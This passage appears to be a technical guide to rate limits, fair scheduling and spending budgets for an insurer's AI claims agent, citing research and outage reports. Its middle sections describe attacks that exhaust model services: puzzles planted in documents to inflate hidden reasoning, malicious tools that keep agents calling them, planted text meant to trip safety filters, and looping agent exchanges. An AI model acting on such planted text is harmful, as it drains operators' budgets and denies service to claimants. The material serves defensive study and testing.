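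A reservation can also be too small. In one of AWS's examples, a request has 4,000 text tokens of chargeable input and a maximum output of 1,250, so AWS reserves 5,250. The actual output is 1,000 tokens. Each output token counts five times in the final charge, which is therefore 4,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 9,000. Several such requests at once could overshoot the limit. An operator that needs a strict limit should apply the weight to the reservation too, which here would give 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250.

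Khan (2026) points out in *Token Budgets* that reservations can fail with reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning, but the stated maximum may not cover it. For these models, the insurer should also use the provider's limit on reasoning.

### Sharing capacity when demand exceeds it

An allowance bucket does not adjust to how busy the service is. It restricts callers even when there is spare capacity, and at busy times it may admit more work than the servers can handle.

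Fair sharing divides the capacity available at the time. Under the usual rule, max-min fairness, callers who want less than an equal share get all they want, and the others divide the rest equally. Suppose a server can process 90,000 text tokens a minute, and three callers want 10,000, 20,000 and 200,000. An equal share is 30,000, so the first two callers get everything they asked for, and the third gets the remaining 60,000.

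Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, applied this rule to model services with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC). A model server works on a batch of requests at once and takes in new ones as others finish and free some memory. VTC chooses whose request goes in next:

1. The server keeps a counter of the service each caller has received. In the researchers' tests, an input text token counts as 1 and an output text token as 2.
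2. When memory is free, the server finds the waiting caller with the lowest counter, takes that caller's oldest request and immediately adds the input to the counter. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
3. As the model writes, the server adds 2 to the caller's counter for every output text token. It therefore never has to predict the length of an answer.
4. When a caller with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises that caller's counter to the lowest counter among those already waiting, unless it is higher already. Otherwise a program that had been idle all night could push the others aside in the morning until its counter caught up.

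Suppose one caller's requests each have 1,000 text tokens of input and 500 of output, and another's each have 200 and 100. Each request counts as 2,000 units for the first caller and 400 for the second. If both callers always have requests waiting, VTC serves about five small requests for each large one. The operator can give a caller double the service by halving what the server adds to that caller's counter.

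Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on the difference in service between any two callers, *f* and *g*, over a period in which both always have requests waiting:

|*W*f − *W*g| ≤ 2 × max(*w*p × *L*, *w*q × *M*)

*W* is the weighted service a caller receives, *w*p and *w*q are the weights for input and output, *L* is the longest possible input, and *M* is the number of text tokens that fit in a batch. In the main tests *M* was 10,000, so the difference could never exceed 40,000 units, however long the callers competed. A proof also shows that no scheduler can guarantee less than half this limit if it keeps the server full and never interrupts an answer.

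They then replayed ten minutes of traffic based on records from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with 27 callers.

| Method | Average difference in service (lower is fairer) | Text tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
| VTC | 252 | 779 |
| VTC without step 4 | 324 | 778 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 694 |
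| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 747 |

The strictest request limit gave the most even service, but it more than halved the server's throughput. The Virtual Token Counter (VTC) scheduler made service fairer than first come, first served without reducing throughput. In another test, the response time of a caller below its share hardly changed as another caller steadily increased its requests to well over its share.

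### What later schedulers add

VTC equalises total service over time, but callers can still face long waits. Its guarantee for a light caller's next request weakens as the number of callers grows. With 27 callers, the same batch size and a server that always delivers at least 2,000 units a second, the guarantee allows a wait of 520 seconds.

*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) measured long waits in practice. Three light callers and one heavy caller each sent a request every two seconds, with 1,000 text tokens of input per request. The light callers asked for 50 tokens of output and the heavy caller for 6,000. The comparison included DLPM, from *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025), a successor to VTC that also tries to reuse text the server has already processed.

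| Method | Time within which 99% of light callers' answers began | Output text tokens per second, all callers |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness control | 217 seconds | 1,402 |
| VTC | 92.5 seconds | 1,145 |
| DLPM | 73.7 seconds | 1,197 |
| A fixed quarter of the memory for each caller | 0.9 seconds | 860 |
| FairInference, 1-second tolerance | 1.1 seconds | 975 |
| FairInference, 5-second tolerance | 1.1 seconds | 1,261 |

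VTC probably did so much worse here than in its own tests because the heavy caller's answers were very long. VTC doesn't interrupt an answer, so each one occupies memory until it ends.

FairInference, a system built by Bali and colleagues, estimates when each text token would appear if every caller had a fixed share of the machine. It sets each token's deadline by adding a tolerance, chosen by the operator, to this estimate, and schedules work to meet those deadlines. The researchers tested it on one processor with a small model. They show that it cannot guarantee the deadlines above a certain rate of incoming text, however large the tolerance. Operators therefore also need a rate limiter, as the researchers suggest, to keep incoming text below that rate.

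Other researchers question what VTC counts. *Equinox* (2025) argues that callers with equal text-token counts can use very different amounts of computing resources, and it keeps separate counters for users' experience and resource use. Lee and colleagues object that an agent's delays accumulate over a task's many calls. Their scheduler, Duru, compares the time a task has taken with the time it would have needed alone, and gives priority to the tasks furthest behind their fair share. It counts an agent and its subagents (the agents it starts) as one task. Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the slowdown near the worst-off 1% of tasks by an average of 44.4%, while the servers did 92% to 127% as much work as under the comparison system. Fairness got worse in one combination, where long inputs slowed the answers the server was already writing.

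The insurer can choose the order in which its gateway sends requests, even though it can't install a scheduler on its provider's servers. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) describes a scheduler that orders requests before they reach the provider. It gives short and heavy requests weighted shares, lets each group use any share the other leaves unused, and never rejects a short request.

### Limits within limits

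With only one limit for the claims agent, a single handler could use up everyone's allowance. The insurer should set limits at several levels:

| Level | Example limit | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | £6,000 a day | The whole bill |
| Handler | £5 a day across all agents | One person's mistake or stolen login |
| Claims agent | £120 a day | A fault that affects every handler |
| Task (one claim) | £1 | An agent stuck in a loop |

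A request has to fit within all four limits, and the gateway deducts its cost from all four in one step. The lower limits can add up to more than the higher ones, because callers are rarely all busy at once. For example, 40 handlers with £5 each could spend £200 between them, but the claims agent's limit would stop them at £120. Anthropic sets limits for a whole organisation and for workspaces within it, and its *Rate Limits API* lets a gateway read the current values.

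A task limit fails if every subagent gets its own. Suppose a claim has a budget of 200,000 text tokens. The claims agent starts five subagents, and each of those starts five more. If each of the 31 agents gets the full budget, together they can use 6.2 million text tokens. If they share one budget, the total stays at 200,000 however many agents there are. The gateway can enforce the shared budget only if every subagent's access token identifies the claim.

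Like the shared refund limit, a shared budget needs a lock so that agents check it and deduct from it one at a time. Khan collected 63 reports of budget overruns from public discussions of agent software and links 11 of them to subagents that drew on the same budget at the same time. The reports show that overruns recur across many products, but they don't establish how common the problem is. In Khan's tests, subagents overspent in all 30 runs when the budget was unlocked and never when it was locked. Khan also built a software library that rejects code that copies a budget or uses it after passing it on. An ordinary locked counter limited spending just as well, but programmers have to remember to use the lock.

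The insurer could instead divide the budget, for example by giving five subagents 15p each and keeping 25p for the main agent. A runaway subagent then can't spend the others' shares, but money may go unused in one share while another runs out.

A task should have other limits besides a spending cap. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool may spend only a few pence each time, so a limit of ten attempts would stop it long before the cap did. According to Zhou and Zhang, Muruaga's system keeps a budget for each session, and ToolFence checks tool calls against assigned budgets.

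### When the allowance runs out

| Response | Where it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Spending caps and suspected attacks | A task may be left half done |
| Slow down | Callers slightly over their limit | Requests stay open longer, and spending continues |
| Queue | Short peaks and overnight work | Callers may give up and send the request again |
| Use a cheaper model | Summaries and first drafts | Answers may get worse without anyone noticing |

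A refusal should include which limit the caller reached and when to try again, as Databricks' error message does. The calling program should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, or refused programs may all retry at the same moment.

The point in a task at which the gateway stops an agent also matters. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a service that cuts off an answer when the output quota runs out. An unfinished letter is a minor problem, but if the claims agent stops after paying a claim and before recording the payment, another agent may pay it again. Before letting the agent pay a claim, the insurer should reserve enough allowance for the steps that follow.

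Queues work best in front of the servers. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) explains that a request in a central queue can still go to the most suitable server, whereas a request already waiting at one server is stuck behind earlier work. The insurer should limit the queue's length and remove requests whose callers have given up.

If the insurer switches to a cheaper, weaker model when a claim's allowance runs out, a claimant can force the switch by uploading hundreds of pages. Refund decisions should wait for the usual model or go to a handler.

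### OWASP's mitigations and identity

OWASP lists 15 mitigations for unbounded consumption, and they depend on identity to different degrees:

| Dependence on identity | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Need to identify the caller | Rate limits and user quotas; stopping one user from taking too many resources; logging and detection of unusual use |
| Need to identify staff | Access controls on models and training systems; an inventory of models; automated deployment with approvals |
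| Work without identity, but more fairly with it | Timeouts and throttling; reduced service under heavy load; limits on queued actions, with added capacity |
| Don't need identity | Limits on input size; isolating the model from networks and internal services; hiding the model's word probabilities; watermarking outputs; training against hostile queries; filtering out text tokens known to cause faults |

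An operator who follows OWASP's rate-limit advice literally will cap the number of requests but not their size, which is also the weakness of the 60-request cap. Limiting input size partly fixes this. If the gateway rejects inputs above 50,000 text tokens, 60 requests a minute can contain at most 3 million tokens. Operators who follow OWASP's advice to add capacity under load also need a spending cap to prevent denial of wallet. Watermarking and hiding probabilities mainly defend against model copying and do little to keep a model available.

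### When limits are too low

A limit that is too low denies service to honest users even when nobody is attacking. The heaviest users are often doing ordinary work. *SMetric* (2026) found that the top 25% of sessions in two records of agent traffic used more than 80% of the text tokens. These sessions therefore averaged more than 3.2 times the overall mean, so a limit at twice the mean would interrupt many of them. At the insurer, such sessions might handle serious injury claims with hundreds of pages of medical reports.

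People also find ways around low limits. A handler who reaches the limit at 3 p.m. may borrow a colleague's login, and the log will then list the handler's requests under the colleague's name.

Before enforcing a limit, the insurer should spend two weeks only recording which requests the limit would have refused. It can then set each limit above legitimate use on the busiest day and name someone who can raise it within minutes. The provider's limit may be harder to change. Anthropic, for example, lets customers request a higher limit in its console once they use at least half of the current one. An insurer that expects a flood of claims after a storm may not qualify until the storm has arrived, so it should test its queue and its second provider in advance.

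### A load test with one hostile caller

The insurer can test its limits by measuring how much one hostile caller delays everyone else:

1. On a test copy of the gateway, a script plays ten ordinary handlers who send typical requests at a fixed rate. After a two-minute warm-up, it records for ten minutes how long each answer takes to begin and to finish. It must keep sending without waiting for answers. Otherwise, the slower the service gets, the fewer requests it receives, and the result looks too good.
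2. The tester repeats the run with a hostile caller who holds a valid credential and uses everything its limits allow. She does this once with many short requests, once with long inputs, once with long outputs and once with an agent that starts subagents.
3. She compares the ordinary handlers' delays with and without the hostile caller and counts how many of their requests the gateway refused.
4. She compares the hostile caller's consumption with *B* + *r* × *t*. If the gateway never refused or delayed any of its requests, it may not have reached its limit, and she has to run the test again with more traffic.

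Suppose 99% of the ordinary handlers' answers normally begin within 1.5 seconds, and the insurer will accept three seconds. When the hostile caller is active, that time rises to 1.8 seconds if it sends short requests, 2.1 seconds if it sends long inputs, and 38 seconds if it requests long outputs. The hostile caller is probably holding too many places at once with its long answers, so a lower limit on simultaneous requests should help. The claims agent's bucket should limit the hostile caller to 300,000 text tokens in ten minutes. If it consumed 900,000, the insurer should check whether three copies of the gateway are each keeping a separate bucket.

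## Requests that respect the limits and still exhaust the service

The hostile caller in the load test uses everything its limits allow. An attacker can also do damage with a few ordinary-looking requests whose text makes the model do far more work than usual. OWASP lists such resource-intensive queries separately from floods.

### Text that makes a model work harder

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, which are inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises two ways to do this. Some chips save energy by skipping calculations whose result is zero, and a sponge example leaves few of them to skip. The other way works because inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of time and energy. For example, a translation system's delay grows in proportion to the length of its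 output, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025).

According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language-processing models whose internals they could inspect. A single input also raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. These systems are much older than today's models, so the figures illustrate the idea's origin but don't measure the present risk.

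Engorgio, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, lengthens the answers of modern language models. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes it as a search for prompts that keep the model from ending its answer. The search requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker can't run it directly on a hosted model. The maximum output length also limits the damage, and anyone who reads the rambling answer can see that something is wrong.

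In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) described a less visible method. They planted a long but harmless puzzle in a web page or document that a reasoning model would read. The model worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then usually answered the user's question as well as before. The user saw only a delay, and the application's operator paid for the extra reasoning.

### Chains of tool calls and agents

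A maximum output length limits each answer, but an agent may generate dozens during a task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious tools that returned the correct result only after an agent had called them repeatedly, with a long request each time. No single answer could exceed 16,384 tokens, but one model averaged more than 57,000 per task across several answers. Other work on the same server slowed to about half its normal speed.

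Long tool results also cost money more than once. An agent usually keeps earlier results in the conversation, and the provider charges for that text again on every later call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input for *N* calls as:

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

Here *P* is the initial input and *T* is the amount each tool result adds. If *P* is 2,000 text tokens and *T* is 1,000, five calls use 20,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 230,000. Four times as many calls use more than 11 times as many tokens. In tests on models such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the attacked sessions with a listed price cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. The most expensive session without an attack cost 2.5 cents.

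Two agents can do the same to each other without a malicious tool. Suppose an invoice has two conflicting totals. The claims agent writes a letter with one total, the reviewing agent rejects it because of the other, and they exchange drafts until something stops them. If each message adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation that both agents reread, 20 model calls again use 230,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues cite *From Shield to Target*, which traced higher costs and delays to harmful text in several places, including messages between agents.

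*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In its attack, a customer adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished, and asks the agent to confirm completion before stopping. If new work keeps arriving, the job never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

| Attack and model | What the researchers counted | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
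| Planted puzzle, GPT-5 | Text tokens of reasoning | 560 | 15,500 | 27.7× |
| Planted puzzle, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Text tokens of reasoning | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |
| Planted puzzle, OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | Text tokens of reasoning | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |
| Malicious tool, Mistral Large | Output text tokens | 87 | 57,255 | 658× |
| Malicious tool, Seed-32B | Output text tokens | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5× |
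| Unfinished job, Qwen3.8 | Tool calls | 5 | 200 | 40× |
| Unfinished job, Sonnet 5 | Tool calls | 5 | 26 | 5.2× |
| Unfinished job, Sonnet 5, another task | Requests to applications | 29 | 2,722.5 | 93.9× |

The largest multipliers mostly reflect small baselines. Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on two sets of factual questions, and the same kind of planted puzzle increased its reasoning by a factor of 13 on one set and 46 on the other. But the model generated similar amounts under attack, 7,150 and 7,440 tokens. The puzzle added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, so operators can plan better with the added amount than with the multiplier.

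These attacks work on current models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, averaged 3,900 text tokens of reasoning under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The size of the increase is harder to predict. For Sonnet 5, it ranged from 1.7 to 93.9 times across tasks, but Yu and colleagues selected those tasks and simulated the unfinished job. Zhou and colleagues tested six older models in a simulator.

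### When the caller is the attacker

Identity controls help when attackers send the requests themselves. The provider can see which customer added the tool and whose tasks keep calling it, then remove the tool and close the account.

In the case Yu and colleagues chose, the attacker doesn't pay for the extra usage. Companies that sell business software often charge a flat subscription but pay their own model provider by the token. The software company knows who is running up the bill, but pays it until it acts. It should therefore cap usage under the flat subscription and apply the cap to everything the customer's agents and tools do.

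Reviewing tools before accepting them doesn't solve the problem. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues gave them, and the best of four research detectors flagged six. A trial on an idle system also looks normal, because the job finishes immediately and the agent stops after one check. A reviewer should test each new tool while other users are changing the data it reads.

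### When an honest agent reads planted text

Kim and colleagues distinguish between users who attack an agent directly and outsiders who can only change what it reads. If an outsider plants malicious text, the gateway attributes the resulting usage to the claims agent and the handler who asked for help.

Suppose the claims agent handles 400 claims between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., at a steady 40 an hour. Each claim costs 10p, including 4p for reasoning, so the agent spends £40 of its £120 daily limit. Someone then adds a puzzle to the invoice template of a chain of repair garages. The puzzle multiplies the reasoning by 20, which is within the range that Kumar and colleagues measured for GPT-5. A claim with an altered invoice costs 6p + 20 × 4p = 86p, which is still below the limit of £1 per claim.

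| Claims with an altered invoice | Average cost per claim | Claims completed | When the £120 runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10p | 400 | It doesn't |
| 10% | 17.6p | 400 | It doesn't |
| 30% | 32.8p | 365 | 5:09 p.m. |
| 50% | 48p | 250 | 2:15 p.m. |
| All | 86p | 139 | 11:29 a.m. |

If half the claims have an altered invoice, 150 claimants have to wait, including many who used other garages. A handler who receives only altered invoices reaches her own £5 limit during her sixth claim. If the insurer raises the limits, it pays more, and if it revokes the agent's access, the insurer itself stops the service.

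Investigators can find the cause in the log if it records which documents each request contained. The extra usage is spread across 40 handlers, but grouping the requests by the company that issued the invoice shows that all of it comes from one chain's invoices.

The insurer can then give work on outside documents a separate budget, divided by source. If the chain's 200 claims normally cost £20 a day, the insurer might set the chain's limit at £40. That covers 46 claims at 86p each, and handlers have to process the remaining 154 by hand. The 200 claims from other sources cost £20 as usual, so the agent spends about £60 and keeps working all day.

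This contains the attack but moves the harm to the chain's customers. A claimant can also put any company's name on an invoice, so the insurer should group documents by something harder to fake, such as the garage account that uploaded them. Documents from unknown sources can share one small budget.

### Getting honest requests refused

An attacker can also deny service without running up costs. Many model services use a safety filter, a program that inspects requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. If a claimant uploads a document with a passage that seems to ask for help with a weapon, the filter may block the whole request, including the handler's harmless question. Spending alerts don't detect this, because a blocked request costs little or nothing.

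The damage can spread if the agent saves the passage in its memory or in a summary that it rereads for other claims. The provider may also treat repeated blocks as abuse and suspend the insurer's account.

Filters that remove suspicious text instead of blocking the request have a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues embedded some of their puzzles in facts that the model needed. Filtering out the puzzles brought the model's reasoning back to normal, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures).

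The insurer should check each document separately before combining it with others. It can then set aside a blocked document, tell the handler which one, and let the agent continue with the rest of the claim. A handler should review blocked documents. If the insurer switched the filter off after a run of false alarms, an attacker could disable it by causing them.

### Caps on requests and tasks

A cap on output and reasoning sets a firm limit on the cost of one request. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on five sets of questions, GPT-5 averaged between 150 and 1,140 text tokens of reasoning normally, and between 2,940 and 6,180 under attack. A cap of 2,500 tokens would have reduced the cost of most attacks. But a model that reaches its cap before it finishes reasoning may return an incomplete or empty answer, and the operator still pays for it. The attacker has then still blocked that request,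 though at a lower cost to the operator. Some honest requests also need far more reasoning than average and can reach the cap. When a claim does, the insurer should send it to a handler instead of retrying automatically, because each retry can use the full cap again.

Caps on a whole task have the same drawback. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on text tokens and tool calls bounded the cost but often didn't stop the attack, which used whatever the limits allowed. Strict limits also stop legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only five consecutive turns with tool calls, the limit interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When they applied that limit only if the conversation was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of them, although a spending cap still stopped seven.

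Releasing money as the agent made progress worked better than a fixed cap. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, the agent completed 13 of 24 honest tasks. When it could earn a budget of up to 16 cents by reaching checked milestones, it completed 22, and the average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The program running the agent checked the milestones, because a malicious tool could falsely report progress. The test used one model, so the insurer should repeat it with its own. The insurer might release 40p at the start of a claim, 30p once the policy details match, and the last 30p once a handler accepts the repair price. A claim that stalls on an altered invoice would then cost at most 40p instead of 86p.

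The insurer can also shorten the tool results that the agent carries from one call to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. When the results were deleted, the agent failed most tasks that depended on them, completing only 2 of 12 with each of two providers. It completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when it kept short summaries, which ordinary software wrote without calling a model.

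### Predicting cost and detecting unusual use

A gateway can estimate how much computation a request will need before admitting it, and hold demanding requests for a person to check. Input length is a poor predictor of that computation. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, planted text made o1's input less than 5% longer but increased its reasoning from 570 to 7,150 tokens. The same text could also mislead a model that reads the input to make the estimate.

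Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on trusted information, such as the user's own question, and setting the amount of reasoning accordingly. At the insurer, the handler could choose the claim type, and the gateway could set the reasoning level from it. A claim that looks simple but turns out to be hard would get too little reasoning, so the handler needs a way to raise the level. The insurer can measure the error by applying the estimates to last month's claims and counting the honest ones that would have exceeded them.

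Anomaly detection flags unusual use while the task is running. Zhang and colleagues' detector stops an agent if one step adds more than 10,000 text tokens to its input, or if the step adds more than 2,000 and that is over three times the length of the first input. It raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 honest runs. Together with fixed limits, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks they tested it on. At the same false alarm rate, the insurer's 400 daily claims would trigger less than one false alarm a day on average.

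The insurer's real rate could be much higher, because a long medical report may add more than 10,000 text tokens in one step. The detector would also miss a planted puzzle of a few hundred text tokens. Monitors that look for suspicious content flagged under 3% of Zhou and colleagues' attacks, and three commercial and open-source guards caught none of Kumar and colleagues' puzzles.

Heavy compute use doesn't prove an attack either. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models repeated the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary fact. A claim form without an accident date might have the same effect, so the insurer should pause a claim that uses too much compute and review it before suspending anyone's access.

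Firm caps should come first, because they work even when nobody recognises the attack. Budgets that grow with progress reduce the harm to difficult claims, and a separate budget for each source protects other claimants. Prediction and detection can then help staff find the cause sooner.

### Replaying expensive inputs

The insurer can check its caps by replaying inputs that it knows to be expensive:

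1. The security staff collect 50 of last year's most difficult honest claims and replace the personal details. They add 50 attack cases, including documents with planted puzzles, a tool that never reports completion, and invoices that make two agents disagree.
2. A tester runs each case ten times on a test copy of the gateway, with dummy payments. One run isn't enough because costs vary widely. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation across 11 runs was three times the mean.
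3. She compares every request's output and reasoning with its cap, using the provider's usage records because the gateway may not see hidden reasoning. She also adds up each claim's cost, including retries and work by other agents.

No request in the 1,000 runs should exceed its cap, and no claim should cost more than £1. If the cap is 8,000 text tokens and the largest request used 11,400, the cap probably covers only the visible answer, and the reasoning still has no limit.

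The tester should also count the honest claims that ended without a usable answer. If 9 of the 50 did, the insurer could raise the cap for those types of claim or send them to a handler from the start. She should repeat the replay whenever the insurer changes models, because a new model may generate far more reasoning from the same document.

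## Keeping the service reachable when identity checks fail or are attacked

The caps at the gateway work only after the gateway has received a request and identified the caller. An attacker without an account can send so much traffic that genuine requests never get that far. Identity checks can also shut out honest users when the checks fail or when an attacker deliberately triggers them.

### Floods that arrive before the check

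Rejecting a network flood at the gateway doesn't help, because the traffic has already filled the insurer's internet connection. The insurer's network provider or a filtering company has to discard it before it reaches that connection.

A login flood needs much less traffic. Login systems check passwords slowly on purpose, to hinder anyone trying to guess passwords from a stolen database. If one check takes a processor a tenth of a second, a server with eight processors can check 80 a second. An attacker who sends 200 invented logins a second can keep the handlers waiting indefinitely.

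The insurer should therefore put cheap checks before expensive ones:

| Order | Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network provider discards kinds of traffic the service never uses | Well-formed requests |
| 2 | The gateway limits requests from each network address | Floods from many addresses |
| 3 | The gateway verifies the access token's signature and expiry | Stolen access tokens |
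| 4 | The tool asks the issuer and applies its own rules | Misuse within the rules |

Handlers in one office may share an address, so the second limit has to be generous. The gateway should deduct from the claims agent's allowance only after the third check. Otherwise a stranger could use up the allowance with forged requests in the agent's name.

Filtering also has to run all the time. Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026, of which 96% ended within ten minutes and 98% stayed under one gigabit a second. A tenth of that rate can overwhelm a server, according to the company's report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare (2026)), and the after-effects can last for hours. Cloudflare sells automatic protection and so profits from recommending it, but staff can't respond by hand to an attack that ends before they read the alert.

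Automatic filters can themselves cause an outage. On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. OpenAI (2026) reported that service initially recovered at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automated flood protection then disrupted it again, and it did not fully recover until about 2:26 p.m. Users returning all at once may have triggered the protection, since their traffic can look like a flood.

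### Floods against AI services

The clearest case is from November 2023, when a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of traffic from many machines at once, disabled ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for several hours between the 7th and the 9th. OpenAI first blamed exceptionally high demand, according to INCIBE's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* reports that one API user received a "Too Many Requests" error. A customer who sees that error may waste time looking for a fault in their own program.

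A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. US prosecutors later charged two brothers with running it. *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (Axios, 2024) reports that the group carried out more than 35,000 attacks in a year. According to Krebs on Security (2024), prosecutors say it offered to shut down internet providers in a chosen country for $500 an hour. A model provider that makes accounts expensive may therefore push attackers towards traffic floods, which need no account.

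In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks" for disruption to its service. For a time it accepted only Chinese phone numbers, according to The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Limiting sign-ups is a sensible way to protect existing users, and DeepSeek said they could log in as usual. But NTD's *DeepSeek Says It Will Limit User Registration After ‘Large-Scale Malicious’ Attacks* (2025) notes that DeepSeek also reported a major outage affecting logins. DeepSeek never specified the attacks, and its app was surging in popularity that week, so legitimate demand may have caused some of the disruption.

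No large AI company appears to have publicly blamed a traffic flood for an outage in 2026. Flood traffic against AI companies rose by as much as 347% month over month in September 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), so the attacks may have continued without succeeding. In March 2026, a surge of new users overwhelmed Anthropic's Claude, according to TRT World's *Anthropic's Claude AI back online after outage as downloads surge*, and DeepSeek's chatbot failed for more than ten hours without explanation.

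On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and Grok's owner an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. An insurer with OpenAI as its main provider and Anthropic as its backup could have lost both, so it also needs a way to handle claims without a model.

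### Controls that shut out honest users

Many systems lock an account after several failed logins. Lockouts stopped most of the password guessing in the ConnectWise case, but they also let an attacker lock out anyone whose username he knows. Suppose the insurer locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. An attacker with the email addresses of all 40 handlers can lock them all out with 200 attempts and keep them out with 400 an hour, which is fewer than seven a minute and too few to trigger a flood filter.

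The insurer can instead slow down repeated attempts from the same source and give each handler's usual computer its own allowance of attempts, which an attacker elsewhere can't use up. Passkeys, which replace the password with a private key on the user's device, remove the need for a lockout because nobody can guess the key. Nobody can guess the private key behind the claims agent's certificate either, so failed attempts by strangers should never lock the agent's identity.

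A credential can also expire without anyone noticing. In a 1Password survey reported by Help Net Security in July 2026, a network administrator at a mid-sized company described a major outage in the previous quarter. An AI agent had been using an expired credential, and nobody knew until systems broke. The cause took a long time to find because the company kept almost no logs for non-human accounts. This is one anonymous anecdote from a vendor's survey, but the fault is easy to reproduce.

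Credentials that last an hour and renew automatically are safer in this respect than those that last a year, because a broken renewal shows up the same day. If the claims agent normally renews its certificate with 30 minutes left, an alarm at 20 minutes gives staff time to act. For a yearly credential, the alarm should go to the owner listed in the inventory a month before expiry. When a service rejects its credential, the agent should stop and report the problem, because constant retries add load.

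The identity provider is a single point of failure for everything that relies on it. In October 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, had trouble and some users couldn't get into Teams or email, according to Techzine's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Teams and Exchange access globally*. During the September 2026 outages, Google's AI Studio had problems with newly created API keys, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Even that narrow fault might have left a customer who had just revoked a leaked key unable to use its replacement.

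### The Cloudflare and Microsoft outages

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with an improvement to access control, as the company was moving database queries from a shared system account to individual users' accounts. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the new permissions made one query, which built a file for detecting bots, return duplicate rows. The extra rows pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries in the software that handles customers' traffic, and that software crashed across Cloudflare's network. ChatGPT was among the services affected, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*.

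Cloudflare also sells a sign-in service, Access. Until 13:05, about an hour and a half after the first errors, most people who tried to sign in through it got an error page. People already signed in could keep working. Most customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage Cloudflare's services, because the login page relied on a bot test that had failed. After engineers restored the file, a backlog of logins and retries slowed the dashboard again for 50 minutes.

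On an older version of Cloudflare's software, every visitor received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots blocked real people too, while those who didn't use it were unaffected. A security layer should therefore have a switch that turns off one faulty check without disabling the rest. Cloudflare has promised more such switches.

Identity appears to have played no part in causing the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, although Microsoft's final review is still to come. The outage also looked like an identity failure at first because users in India reported login problems (The Indian Express, *Microsoft outage*). ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) lists three causes from Microsoft's preliminary report: a bug in the gateway servers, extra load after Teams switched to those servers, and the loss of nearly 14% of their capacity. As servers failed, their traffic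 moved to the remaining ones and overwhelmed them too, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

According to Microsoft's preliminary report, summarised in International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*, the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that it also disrupted OpenAI's and Anthropic's connectors for Microsoft 365. Even an agent with a valid credential couldn't read its user's email.

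### Failing open or failing closed

When a tool can't reach the identity provider, it must either fail open, which keeps it available but admits anyone, or fail closed, which shuts out everyone, including the handlers.

A tool should fail closed if a wrongly admitted request could do harm that nobody can reverse. It should fail open only if someone can catch or undo the action later and a delay would do more harm. For the insurer's four tools, this gives:

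| Tool | Harm if it admits anyone | Harm if it refuses everyone | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Strangers read customers' files | Handlers can't answer questions | Closed, except for recently approved access |
| Documents | Strangers read medical reports and bank details | Claims wait | Closed, with the same exception |
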